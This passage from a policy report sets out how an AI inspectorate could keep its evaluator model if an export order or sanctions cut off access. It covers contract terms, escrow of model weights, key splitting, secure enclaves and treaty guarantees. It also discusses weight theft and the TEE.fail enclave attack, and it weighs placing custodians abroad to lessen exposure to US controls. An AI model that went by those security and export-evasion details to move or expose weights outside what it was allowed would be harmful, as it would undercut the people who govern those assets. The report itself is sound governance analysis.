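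A *sanctions clause* usually lets a company stop when continuing might expose it to sanctions, so a cautious supplier can leave long before the law requires it to. An inspectorate should accept the clause only for cases where the law forbids the service, and should ask for a written legal opinion that explains why it does.

If the contract promises only Mythos 5, the provider may owe nothing once supplying it becomes unlawful, so the contract should name substitutes. Otherwise, the provider could probably refuse to supply another model on similar reasoning to a 2024 UK Supreme Court ruling about a shipping contract. The United States had sanctioned the parent of RTI, a company that owed the shipowner MUR payments in dollars. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover the cost of conversion, but MUR refused and relied on the contract's force majeure clause. The clause required reasonable efforts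 to overcome the problem, but the court ruled that MUR did not have to accept something the contract did not provide for.

European law can sometimes prevent a company from using foreign sanctions as grounds for ending a contract. Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank after the United States reimposed sanctions. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court can annul such a termination if the company acted to comply with sanctions covered by the EU's blocking statute. The national court must also consider whether annulment would harm the company disproportionately. The statute does not yet cover the sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC), though the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) asks the Commission to change that. If the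 statute covered them, a European company might be unable to use its sanctions clause against the ICC.

Several remedies can still apply after an order. The inspectorate can stop paying, leave without a penalty, recover its data and demand that service resume as soon as the law allows. A provider can also promise compensation if an order interrupts service, because paying it does not require defying the order. But if the inspectorate itself is under sanctions, the law may forbid even compensation and help with moving, unless a licence covers them. The contract therefore protects the inspectorate much better against an order like June's than against a sanctions designation.

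### The gap between an outage and a lasting loss

Lawyers who advised companies after the June order found that ordinary contracts did not fit an 18-day suspension. Spencer Fane places it between short technical outages, for which customers typically get a credit against their fees, and long periods of unavailability, which may let them end the contract. A customer that lost Fable 5 for 18 days needed more than a small credit but might not yet have had the right to terminate.

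The UN's conditions have the same gap. They let the UN treat a supplier as permanently unable to perform after 90 days of force majeure, five times as long as the June order lasted. The UN can end the contract sooner, on seven days' notice, but that would not restore an inspectorate's access to its evaluator.

Spencer Fane proposes remedies that increase with the length of the suspension and depend on its cause: notice, lower fees, help with migration and finally a right to terminate. Bristows adds a fee reduction if the customer has to use a less capable model. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) asks what would happen to a company's essential work if a model disappeared with 48 hours' notice or less, and advises companies to find out what remedies they have.

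These firms wrote for businesses, which mostly lose money during a suspension. An inspectorate loses evidence and should set much shorter deadlines. For a 30-day inspection, they might look like this:

| Time since the model stopped | What the provider owes, as far as the law allows |
|---|---|
| One hour | Written notice of the cause, and of the models and users affected |
| Same day | The best named substitute that is still lawful; no further fees for the lost model |
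| Two working days | A licence application; all transcripts, settings and records |
| Five days | Engineers to help the inspectors adapt their tests to the substitute |
| Ten days | Release from the contract and an agreed payment towards repeating the inspection |

Ten days is already a long time, since the inspectors could have tested 40 of the 60 behaviours.

### Microsoft's promise to go to court

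A provider can also promise to fight an order. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft announced that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously" contest the order, including in court. Its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission would make the promise legally binding on the whole company. Microsoft pointed out that it had sued the US executive branch four times during the Obama administration.

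Microsoft planned to rely on European partners to keep services running if it lost in court. It would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use it, an arrangement close to escrow. A year later, two Microsoft executives reported in *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) that the promise was now in the contracts and that Microsoft had a continuity partnership with Delos Cloud, a German company.

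An inspectorate would not get this protection automatically, because an international body in Vienna is neither a national government nor the European Commission. The promise also covers orders to stop cloud operations in Europe, and it is unclear whether an order to cut off one customer would count. The sanctions on Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor, named only him and did not require Microsoft to stop its cloud operations in Europe. An informal request, like the one about the UK institute, may not count either, because it is not an order.

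The promise also depends on working courts. Directions on Microsoft (2025), which advises Microsoft's customers, noted that the company's president, Brad Smith, had not said what would happen if the administration ignored a ruling. RUSI thinks it is nearly impossible to expect consistent commitments to Europe from AI companies under the present pressure from Washington.

Timing is a more basic problem, because a provider with a duty to sue would still have had to obey the June letter before challenging it. Suppose it sued on the next working day, a Monday, and a judge suspended the order a week later, which is optimistic in a national security case. The model would have been unavailable for ten days instead of 18. In the invented inspection, access would return on day 22, leaving five days to work with the evaluator. The inspectors could run the 80 extra audits of the suspicious behaviour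 in one day, but they could not finish testing the other 36 behaviours.

A lawsuit can still succeed. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, and that a federal judge found the measures unenforceable and apparently designed to punish the company. But Anthropic got the June order withdrawn by negotiating, and a contractual duty to sue might have made those talks harder. The inspectorate should therefore give the provider a few days at most to negotiate before it has to sue.

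A promise to litigate is more useful when the government gives notice. A 30-day wind-down period under a sanctions licence would give a court time to act before the service stopped, and 180 days would give it much more.

### Exit plans in EU law

EU law already makes some customers prepare to lose a supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If a firm relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function, it must have a plan for leaving that service. It has to identify alternatives, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must also provide an adequate transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

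An inspectorate could adopt the same rule as financial firms. A realistic test would be to switch off the evaluator model without warning during a practice inspection and time how long the inspectors take to produce reliable results with another model.

The International Criminal Court's preparations show how much work this involves. Besides replacing its office software, the court made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Nieuws.nl. It also paid staff months in advance in case the payroll failed, which deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan called a "buffer" against sanctions.

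The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, puts more of the burden on suppliers. As adopted, it lets a cloud customer switch to another supplier without giving more than two months' notice. The old supplier must then help with the move and maintain the service, normally for up to 30 days, or for up to seven months if the shorter period is technically unfeasible. The customer then gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching.

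The Act protects customers in the EU, so it could help an inspectorate in Vienna or The Hague but not one in Geneva. It probably covers many AI models sold as cloud services. The inspectorate could take its transcripts and settings with it, but not the evaluator model, which belongs to the provider.

Both laws depend on the old supplier being able to continue service during the transition. That is realistic when a provider retires a model or a customer chooses to leave, but it would not have been in June, when continuing for another 30 days would have been a crime.

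### United Nations terms on immunity and arbitration

The UN's contract conditions would protect an inspectorate better against its provider than any standard AI contract. The supplier can terminate only for cause and with 30 days' notice, and starting an arbitration does not count as a cause. The UN can terminate without giving a reason, on 60 days' notice. If a court bars the UN from using a service, the supplier must get permission for the UN to continue, replace the service with one at least as good, or refund the price. That term is part of the rules on patents and copyright, so it would probably not cover an export control letter, but an inspectorate could extend it to one.

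Disputes go to arbitration if the parties cannot settle them within 60 days. The arbitrators follow rules written by the UN's trade law commission and decide by general principles of international commercial law. Arbitration keeps the case out of the courts of the company's home state. The arbitrators can order temporary measures, but only after they are appointed, and the commission's rules do not provide for an emergency arbitrator to act sooner.

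The conditions also preserve the UN's legal immunities. Similar immunities would normally protect an inspectorate from lawsuits and its transcripts from seizure, but they would not cover the provider.

The UN's own terms contain this conflict. A supplier may not accept instructions from any outside authority about its work for the UN, yet it must comply with all laws that bear on that work. A provider that received a letter like June's could hardly do both. The terms do not list government orders as force majeure, so the UN might have a claim for compensation, although arbitrators could well excuse the provider because performing the contract would have been illegal. If the provider obeyed its government, the UN could also immediately cancel the contract and any others it had with that company. That might worry a company that sells a lot to the UN, but cancelling would not restore an inspectorate's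 access to its evaluator model.

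## Holding the model's weights in escrow

*Escrow* might restore the inspectorate's access to an evaluator model when the provider refuses to run it or is forbidden to, which even a good contract can't do. The provider deposits a copy of the model with a third party, who must hand it to the inspectorate if agreed events occur. This would work well if the provider refused service or retired the model, but much less well against a government order, because handing over the copy may also need that government's permission.

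### How software escrow works

Businesses already use escrow for software they depend on. The supplier deposits its source code with an escrow agent, and the customer is the beneficiary. According to Escode, an escrow agent, the supplier regularly updates the deposit to match the version in use. The agent checks that the code is complete, free of malware and capable of producing a working program. If the supplier becomes insolvent, the agent releases the deposit to the customer. Codekeeper, another agent, also lists the end of support and a material breach of contract as reasons for release.

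The agreement has to settle what happens if the two sides dispute a release, and what the customer may do with the code after it is released. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement*, a template for New York, covers these in separate clauses.

Some organisations make escrow compulsory. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, requires companies that run domain registries to deposit their data with an agent it has approved, as Escode's *Built for Regulatory Alignment* explains.

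An escrow deposit must contain more for an online service, such as an AI model behind an API, than for installed software. If the supplier disappears, customers can keep running a program they have installed, and they need the source code only to repair it. Customers of an online service have nothing to run, so the deposit must let somebody rebuild the whole service.

An inspectorate would have to change some of the usual terms. The ordinary reasons for release don't include a government order, so the agreement should name an event that the agent can easily confirm, such as 24 hours without service, whatever the cause. The procedure also has to be fast. In the hypothetical 30-day inspection, which lost its evaluator on day 12, giving the provider ten working days to object before release would delay the copy until about day 26, the last day the inspectors had planned to use it. The agent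 should instead release the copy first and take it back if the provider wins the dispute.

### Whether anyone does this with AI models

Escode and Codekeeper advertise escrow for AI, and Codekeeper lists model weights among the things it protects. But these services seem to suit companies that build products on somebody else's model. Codekeeper says customers can restart the deposited system "on the same model or a different one", which suggests the deposit may not include the underlying model.

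No leading AI company appears to have announced a deposit of a closed model's weights for a customer's benefit. Outside evaluators rarely get such weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that this access goes mostly to people with deep ties to a developer, such as its employees, and that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep its test questions secret.

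The nearest precedents involve the code of cloud services. Microsoft promised that its European partners could use copies of its code kept in Switzerland if a court required the company to suspend services. Read literally, that promise would not have covered the June letter, which came from a cabinet secretary rather than a court. It is also unclear whether the Swiss store exists yet. In February, Microsoft (2026) told Swiss customers that it "will store" the copies there, and Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel did not mention the store in their progress report two months later.

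Amazon has made a similar promise for its European Sovereign Cloud. According to The Stack, authorised employees who live in the EU will have independent access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain the service. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked whether the service would still rely on licences, updates or control systems that someone outside the EU could revoke. An inspectorate should ask the same question about a deposited model.

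### What the deposit must contain

The weights are the most valuable part of the deposit, but the inspectorate can't use them alone. It would also need:

- the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number (with the wrong tokenizer, the model produces nonsense);
- the inference code, which runs the weights on the chips;
- the settings, including any instructions the provider adds, the randomness of the answers and the precision of the stored weights;
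- the filters that screen requests and answers, in the version agreed for inspections;
- the tool software that lets the model read files, run commands and work with a testing program such as Petri;
- installation instructions, and a licence to use all of this after release.

The inference code may be the hardest part to get. Providers keep much of it secret, and when Trask and colleagues ran a Google model outside its usual setting, they found it too much work to replace the proprietary parts with open-source ones. If a provider runs its models on chips of its own design, as Google does, the deposit would also need to include a version of the code that runs on chips the inspectorate can buy.

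Without the filters, the copy would respond to tests that the live service blocks, so inspectors couldn't directly compare results from before and after the switch. They wouldn't need the training data, which Codekeeper also lists, because they want to run the model, not retrain it. Leaving the data out would make the deposit less valuable to a thief.

Ordinary escrow updates the deposit to match the live product. An inspectorate needs the version it has calibrated, even after the provider has replaced it, so the provider should deposit each new version without removing the old one. The inference code does need updates, because new chips and drivers can stop old code from working.

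### Checking that the copy works

A provider could deposit an incomplete or weaker model, by mistake or on purpose, and the inspectorate might not notice until it needed the copy.

The agent can start with a *cryptographic hash*, a checksum that nobody can in practice reproduce with a different file. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that a model's producer sign its claims about the model, which ties the producer's identity to them. If the provider signed a statement that a certain hash belonged to a certain version, it couldn't easily blame somebody else for a wrong file, but the hash wouldn't show that the file works.

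To check that the deposit is complete, someone has to start the model. Escode, an escrow agent, sells several levels of testing, from a rebuild in the supplier's own environment to a full replica that Escode builds independently. An inspectorate needs the independent replica, because a test on the supplier's computers could succeed by using a component missing from the deposit. Once the model runs, inspectors can give it their reference set of known faults.

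The inspectors should then give the live service the same test set. Suppose each copy finds about 80% of 1,000 known faults. Chance alone would rarely make the two results differ by more than 3.5 percentage points, so a larger gap would be a reason to investigate. With only 100 faults, the margin would be 11 points, and a slightly degraded copy could easily pass. Comparing the probabilities that the two copies assign to each possible next word would be far more sensitive, if the provider agreed to disclose them.

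A mismatch could also mean that the live service had changed. In a draft internet standard, Sharif warns that API providers could silently substitute weaker models, and proposes signing both the weights and each answer. If providers adopted something like this, inspectors could match a live answer to the deposited weights.

The full test requires unencrypted weights, so someone could steal them, and giving the tester access might count as an export. An agent could run the test on its own machines in the United States, using only staff who are not foreign persons, since US rules don't treat a transfer between such people within the country as an export. The agent could then encrypt the tested copy, record the encrypted file's hash and send the file abroad. A custodian there could check the file against that hash every month without being able to read the weights.

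### Chips, money and staff

If the evaluator model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so seven chips would be slightly too few. Eight chips, which fit in one server, would leave 128 gigabytes free. The model needs that space as working memory, mostly to keep track of its current conversations.

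One server would probably be fast enough. The hypothetical inspection sends 4,800 requests a day, or one every 18 seconds. If each answer took a minute, the server would handle three or four requests at a time, plus whatever the judge model needed.

The real evaluator could be larger. Some Chinese models already have more than 2 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would require at least 15 chips and therefore two servers. Storing the weights at lower precision would require fewer chips but might change the model's answers.

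Staff would probably cost more than chips. If a server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, two servers, one of them a spare, would cost $200,000 a year. If each used 10 kilowatts all year at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about $35,000. Four engineers at $250,000 each would cost $1 million, about four-fifths of the total. These figures are rough assumptions, and the salary is half the lower figure that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

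The inspectorate should install the servers before it needs them. If it waited and rented computers from an American cloud company, the order that stopped the evaluator might stop the rental too. Until the inspectorate needs them, the servers could run the open-weight models in the reference set.

### Why an order could block the release

Sending readable weights to a custodian abroad is an export, even if the custodian never uses them. If the rules at the time require a licence for weights, the provider has to get one before making the deposit. The harder problem comes when the custodian has to hand the copy over.

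BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of US export rules, covers items of US origin "wherever located", so an American model in a Swiss vault is still subject to those rules. Sending it from Zurich to Vienna is a re-export. If the custodian and the inspectorate are both in Vienna, handing it over is probably a transfer within the country, which the rules define as a change in end use or end user. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers.

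Suppose a provider deposits a copy of its model in January and receives a letter like Lutnick's in June. The provider shuts off the service, so the escrow agreement requires the custodian to release the copy to the inspectorate. But the same letter requires a licence for that release, and the custodian cannot hand over the copy without one.

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, so a custodian that had not received one might still be free to act. However, BIS could write to the custodian the same day, and few escrow companies would risk criminal penalties by acting before then.

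Encrypting the weights can avoid the need for export permission when they are deposited, but not when the inspectorate needs to use them. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong encryption protects it from end to end, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and it is not deliberately stored in China or another arms-embargoed country. Anyone who hands over the key, knowing that this will release the weights, still needs the same permission as for exporting the weights themselves.

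### Three possible answers to an export order

**A custodian outside the United States** would be harder to punish, but US rules would still cover the weights it holds. A commercial escrow company probably has American customers and would not want to lose them. A public institution in the host state might be more willing to release the copy, and a local court could perhaps order it to. Under BIS's rules, however, complying with foreign law doesn't excuse breaking American law. The provider might also refuse a custodian known to be willing to defy the US government, since officials could accuse the provider of planning to evade the rules.

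The inspectorate could ask for **an advance licence** for the release when the provider makes the deposit. But under BIS's *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses*, the bureau can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence "without notice". eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures* confirms that it can do the same to standing exceptions. An advance licence would still be useful, because officials would have to withdraw it to block the release, rather than just leave an application unanswered.

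The exception for nuclear inspectors is a good template for the wording. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* lets exporters send equipment and software to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, Toronto or Tokyo for use in inspections. The agency may take them to any country if it keeps control of them and returns them when it no longer needs them. Similar terms would let an AI inspectorate carry a model to a laboratory in Beijing, but this exception doesn't cover technology, which is how the AI Diffusion Rule classified weights. The exception for chemical weapons inspectors covers some technology, mainly for maintaining equipment, training and visiting sites. An AI version should name weights explicitly. A standing licence written into a treaty would be harder to withdraw.

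The safest option is probably a copy that the inspectorate already holds. If the inspectorate runs that copy in its own building for the purpose it originally declared, nothing crosses a border and neither the end use nor the end user changes, so a new licence requirement for exports and transfers would have nothing obvious to apply to. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can order a shipment back while it is on its way, but the rule on revoking licences doesn't mention copies that have arrived. If the original export needed a licence, its conditions might still restrict how the inspectorate used the copy.

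The inspectorate should describe the intended use broadly from the start, so that inspecting another company's model doesn't count as a new use. The copy must also run without having its software keys renewed. If a licence requirement comes into force after delivery, later keys need a licence too, so inference code with an annual key could stop working within a year. Without a licence, the provider also couldn't send new versions or perhaps repair the old one.

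### Sanctions on the inspectorate

Sanctions could freeze the inspectorate's right to the deposited weights. The US sanctions rules relating to the International Criminal Court, reprinted by CustomsMobile, define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever" and interests that are "present, future, or contingent". The right to receive a model if its provider stops serving it looks like a contingent interest, so if the United States sanctioned the inspectorate under similar rules, an American custodian would probably have to freeze the deposit.

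A lawsuit wouldn't help much, because under OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025), an unlicensed transfer of frozen property is void, and so is a court judgment against that property. A transfer made before the listing counts only if the holder of the property had written notice of the transfer or had acknowledged it in writing. The inspectorate should get such an acknowledgment on the day of the deposit, though it would still need a licence to collect anything from an American custodian.

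American law would not require a foreign custodian to freeze the deposit, but the custodian would risk being put on the sanctions list itself if it helped the inspectorate. A sanctions licence obtained in advance has the same weakness as an export licence, because OFAC can withdraw it.

A copy in the inspectorate's own building would again be the most useful. No American would hold it, so nobody in the United States could freeze it. But American inspectors might have to stop working with it, and the provider could no longer help. The provider might also claim that the licence to use the model had ended, so the inspectorate should pay for a permanent licence at the start.

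### Splitting the key

A provider will hesitate to let any single organisation decrypt its weights. It could encrypt them and divide the key among five custodians so that any three together can recover the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979.

The method relies on simple geometry. Two points determine a straight line, and three points with different horizontal positions determine a parabola (or a line, in a special case). Suppose the key is 7. The provider picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and uses them in the formula

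$$y = 7 + 3x + 2x^2$$

It gives each custodian one point on the curve:

| Custodian (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (y) | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |

Any three custodians can work out the curve and find its value at x = 0, which is the key. With custodians 1, 3 and 5, the calculation is

$$\tfrac{15}{8}\cdot 12 - \tfrac{5}{4}\cdot 34 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 72 = 7$$

Two custodians can't find the key, because curves through their two points can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic with remainders, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

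If three of the five shares are needed to release the model, it takes three custodians to steal it and three to block its release. A provider worried about theft might ask for four shares to be required instead. It would then take four custodians to steal the model, but only two to block its release, and those two could be the provider and one frightened escrow company.

Where the custodians are based also has legal consequences. If three are outside the United States, they can recover the key without American help, although doing so after an order might still break US law. But those three would together hold the means of decryption, so the deposit might count as an export from the first day. If only two are abroad, the encryption exemption probably applies, but an order to the three American custodians would block the release. If exporting the weights needs no licence at the time of the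 deposit, the provider can treat the deposit as an export, and the inspectorate should ask for three foreign custodians.

Splitting the key protects the weights only until the custodians combine their shares. Whoever then has the key can decrypt the weights and keep a copy.

### Using the model without reading it

A *secure enclave* could solve that problem. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that the computer's owner can run a program there without reading it. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can bring secrets to an enclave and let a program use both. Adapted to escrow, their method might work like this:

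1. The inspectorate starts an enclave on its own servers. Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off, so the provider and its cloud company should not be the host.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. Each custodian compares the hash with that of the approved software. If they match, the custodian sends its share of the key through an encrypted connection.
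4. The enclave combines three shares and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.
5. Inspectors send messages to the model and receive its answers. The approved software has no function for exporting the weights.

The tests would stay hidden from the provider, and the weights from the inspectors. The signed hash, or *attestation*, could also help if a state disputed a finding. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed record that links each evaluation to the exact model, scoring guide and input. An inspectorate could show the state such a record to prove which model had run and that nobody had altered the answer, though it wouldn't prove that the answer was right. Bicakci also finds that computing directly on encrypted data is impractical by several orders of magnitude for large language models.

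Enclaves add new ways to lose access. Fortanix, a data security company, sells a system that releases the key only after the hardware and software pass its checks, with no manual override, so the model wouldn't start if a routine update changed the software slightly. The main manufacturers of suitable chips are American, and a US order might stop them from providing certificates or updates. The inspectorate should therefore store the certificates itself and regularly restart the model with the internet disconnected. Microsoft already offers to run some AI models offline on customers' own machines, according to Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, so the basic arrangement is commercially possible.

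### Enclave trials and the risk of theft

Trials so far have been small. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined put a model and a set of biology questions into an enclave, and each side had to approve the test code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the test took under two hours once everything was in place. But the test used only five rows of data, according to Trask and colleagues. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the questions were also public, so neither side risked exposing a secret.

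In 2026, Trask and colleagues placed Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with a single 80-gigabyte chip. AVERI, an evaluation institute, tested it on unpublished questions about subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another test with its own private questions. Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the hardware.

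This trial protected real secrets but required a lot of trust in Google. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code that ran the model. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. An inspectorate that wanted protection from an American order could hardly leave all of these jobs to an American provider.

The one-trillion-parameter evaluator would need eight larger chips working together, and Trask and colleagues describe enclaves spread across many machines as their next step. An evaluator would also have to send text to an inspected model outside the enclave at every turn, whereas these trials only had to return the results of a fixed set of questions.

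Providers have good reason to worry about theft. Their weights cost an enormous amount to develop, and a thief could run the model without safeguards or monitoring. An enclave normally protects a customer from a cloud company, which would lose business if it were caught spying. Here, the host would be an organisation that employed officials from rival states and kept the machines in its building for years. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, academic researchers extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves with a cheap device attached to the memory. Trask and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they write that even someone who physically inspected the memory couldn't read the data.

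The inspectorate would therefore need physical security as well. It could put the servers in a sealed room and let the provider check the seals, just as both sides would check the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe. It could also limit how much data leaves the enclave each day. If each of the 4,800 daily answers took up 4 kilobytes, the enclave would send out about 19 megabytes a day. With a daily limit of 20 megabytes, smuggling out 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take about 137 years. The limit would stop a slow leak through the network, but it would not stop someone who attached a device to the servers' memory.

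A provider might be more willing to deposit a model after releasing a better one. The older version would tempt thieves less, and the inspectorate would already have measured its detection rates. But if the provider waits too long, the inspectorate may be able to download an open-weight model that is just as good.

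## Treaty guarantees and a second model in reserve

Only states can promise to let a provider keep serving an inspectorate, or to let an escrow agent release the model's weights. They can make those promises in the treaty that creates the inspectorate. The inspectorate can also keep a second model ready in case a state breaks its promise.

### Five promises for the treaty

The treaty could give the inspectorate a standing export licence, an exemption from sanctions, immunity for its property and archives, and a minimum notice period before any cutoff. It could also set rules for inspections that a cutoff interrupts.

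The UN already has something like the first and third of these under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the United States joined in 1970. The convention makes the UN's property immune from search and confiscation and protects its archives wherever they are. It also lifts export restrictions on "articles" that the UN imports or exports for its official use.

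It is unclear whether a file of model weights is an article. API access almost certainly isn't covered, because the UN wouldn't be importing anything. An AI treaty should therefore explicitly cover both weights and API access. It should also count transcripts on the provider's computers as part of the inspectorate's archives. Otherwise, the home state could argue that the transcripts are the company's records and demand to see them.

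The table shows how the United States might put each promise into effect, and who could undo it.

| Promise | Form in American law | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing export licence | An exception in the export regulations, or an act of Congress | BIS, without notice, if it is only in the regulations; otherwise Congress |
| Exemption from sanctions | A general licence, or an exception in the emergency powers act of 1977 | OFAC, at any time, if it is only a licence; otherwise Congress |
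| Immunity | An executive order under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, or an act of Congress | The president, by another order; otherwise Congress |
| Notice period | An act of Congress that delays any order against the inspectorate | Congress |
| Extension or adverse finding | None, because the inspectorate applies the rule itself | The treaty's members, by amending it |

### How well the promises would hold

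American courts don't enforce every treaty as domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice because the relevant treaties needed an act of Congress to take effect in American courts. A treaty that promised the inspectorate an export licence might therefore bind the United States under international law, but a provider in California that relied on it could still be prosecuted.

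Congress can also override a treaty with a later law, but judges expect the law to do so explicitly. In 1987 Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's offices in the United States, and the government tried to shut the PLO's mission to the UN in New York. The UN objected that this would break the agreement under which it has its headquarters there. In June 1988 a federal judge sided with the mission because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the agreement.

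The mission stayed open while the court considered the case, but an evaluator model would probably become unavailable on the first day, because a provider has to obey an order before it can challenge it. The notice period is therefore the most useful of the five promises, provided that Congress makes any order to cut off access sooner legally void. A provider could then lawfully ignore a letter like the one Anthropic received in June until the notice period ended. Sixty days would let the inspectors finish any 30-day inspection they had already started and complete most of the preparations for switching models.

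A government will want an exception for emergencies. The treaty could limit that exception to one named model and require the provider to supply its next best one.

A sanctions exemption would also offer little protection without an act of Congress. Congress has already amended the 1977 act to exempt informational materials, and it could do the same for the inspectorate. Because OFAC has read that exemption narrowly, the new one should list everything the inspectorate needs: API access, weights, updates, technical help and payments.

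Immunity is the easiest guarantee for the inspectorate to get, but it offers the least protection. The president grants it by executive order, as past presidents did for the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates, and can withdraw it the same way. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the 1945 act gives international organisations only as much immunity as foreign governments have. Foreign governments can be sued over their commercial activities, and renting a model looks like a commercial activity.

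A treaty would bind some other home states more tightly. The French constitution ranks treaties above ordinary laws, as long as the other parties apply them too, and Dutch courts must set aside a law that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. China has no general rule of this kind. Its commerce ministry would probably have to write an exemption into the export rules, and could presumably remove it later.

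Any state can also leave the treaty. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days'. An AI treaty could keep its guarantees in force after a state withdraws, as the Energy Charter Treaty does by protecting existing investments for 20 years. Two years would be enough for an inspectorate to replace its evaluator. A government could also repeal its domestic law, but that would require its legislature to act, which takes longer than giving notice of withdrawal.

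### Making a cutoff count against the state that caused it

The fifth promise doesn't depend on the home state's courts, because the inspectorate itself would add the lost days to the inspection, plus the time it needed to recheck the evaluator. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. An AI treaty should make the extension automatic, because a state that benefits from a delay has no reason to agree.

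If the home state is also the inspected state, the treaty could go further and treat untested behaviours as unverified. In the hypothetical 30-day inspection, the developer would have passed at most 24 tests and could not release its model until inspectors had finished the other 36. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. Under its standard agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report a state to the UN Security Council for being "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone missing, even without proof that any has. The agency's board reported North Korea on this basis in 1993.

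Fairness is harder to achieve when the state that cuts off the model is not the state being inspected. If the United States cuts off a model during an inspection in China, an extension punishes the Chinese developer for something Washington did. The treaty could let that developer release its model provisionally if the finished tests had found nothing serious. That would give the United States a reason not to interfere, but it would be risky if the unfinished tests were the important ones. Switching to a second model would be better for everybody.

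The inspectorate would also need to know who caused the cutoff. Outsiders took more than three weeks to learn of the White House's role in withholding models from the UK institute. The treaty could require the home state to declare within three days whether it had ordered or requested a cutoff, and treat silence as a yes.

### How existing inspectorates limit their dependence

The IAEA has always needed outside help to do its work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how it looks for secret nuclear sites partly with voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. More than 20 governments also run support programmes that develop equipment for the IAEA, train its staff and lend it experts.

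The IAEA limits this dependence in several ways. It owns the cameras and seals that it leaves in nuclear plants, and it tests new equipment before inspectors may use it, whoever paid for the development. It has its own laboratory outside Vienna and sends samples to a network of others in member states. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency compares three streams of information: what a state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including open sources. For the third stream, it built its own database, which no supplier can switch off. The database automatically collects news, scientific papers and company announcements and refreshes twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand.

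The agency's access to satellite images is less secure. In 1993 its board looked at American intelligence images of North Korea, and the agency now buys images from several commercial companies. But in April 2026 the US asked the whole industry to withhold images of Iran, so an inspectorate with three American suppliers would have been little better off than one with a single supplier.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the closest thing to a rule on evaluator models. Its member states approve a list of inspection equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on verification, the organisation keeps that equipment in its own custody, calibrates it and protects it against tampering, and the inspected state may not stop inspectors from bringing it. An AI treaty could put the evaluator model on such a list. But the inspectorate could not meet the custody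 requirement for a model it reached only through an API.

When the OPCW sends samples away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must examine them. Laboratories earn that status through regular proficiency tests and can lose it if they do badly. About two dozen laboratories in different countries are designated, so the work could continue if a government closed its own.

This system faced a serious challenge in 2018, when Russia's foreign minister announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical after the nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW replied that the chemical came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratory's work. An AI inspectorate that plants known faults to test its evaluators could face a similar challenge, so it should announce the practice before the first inspection.

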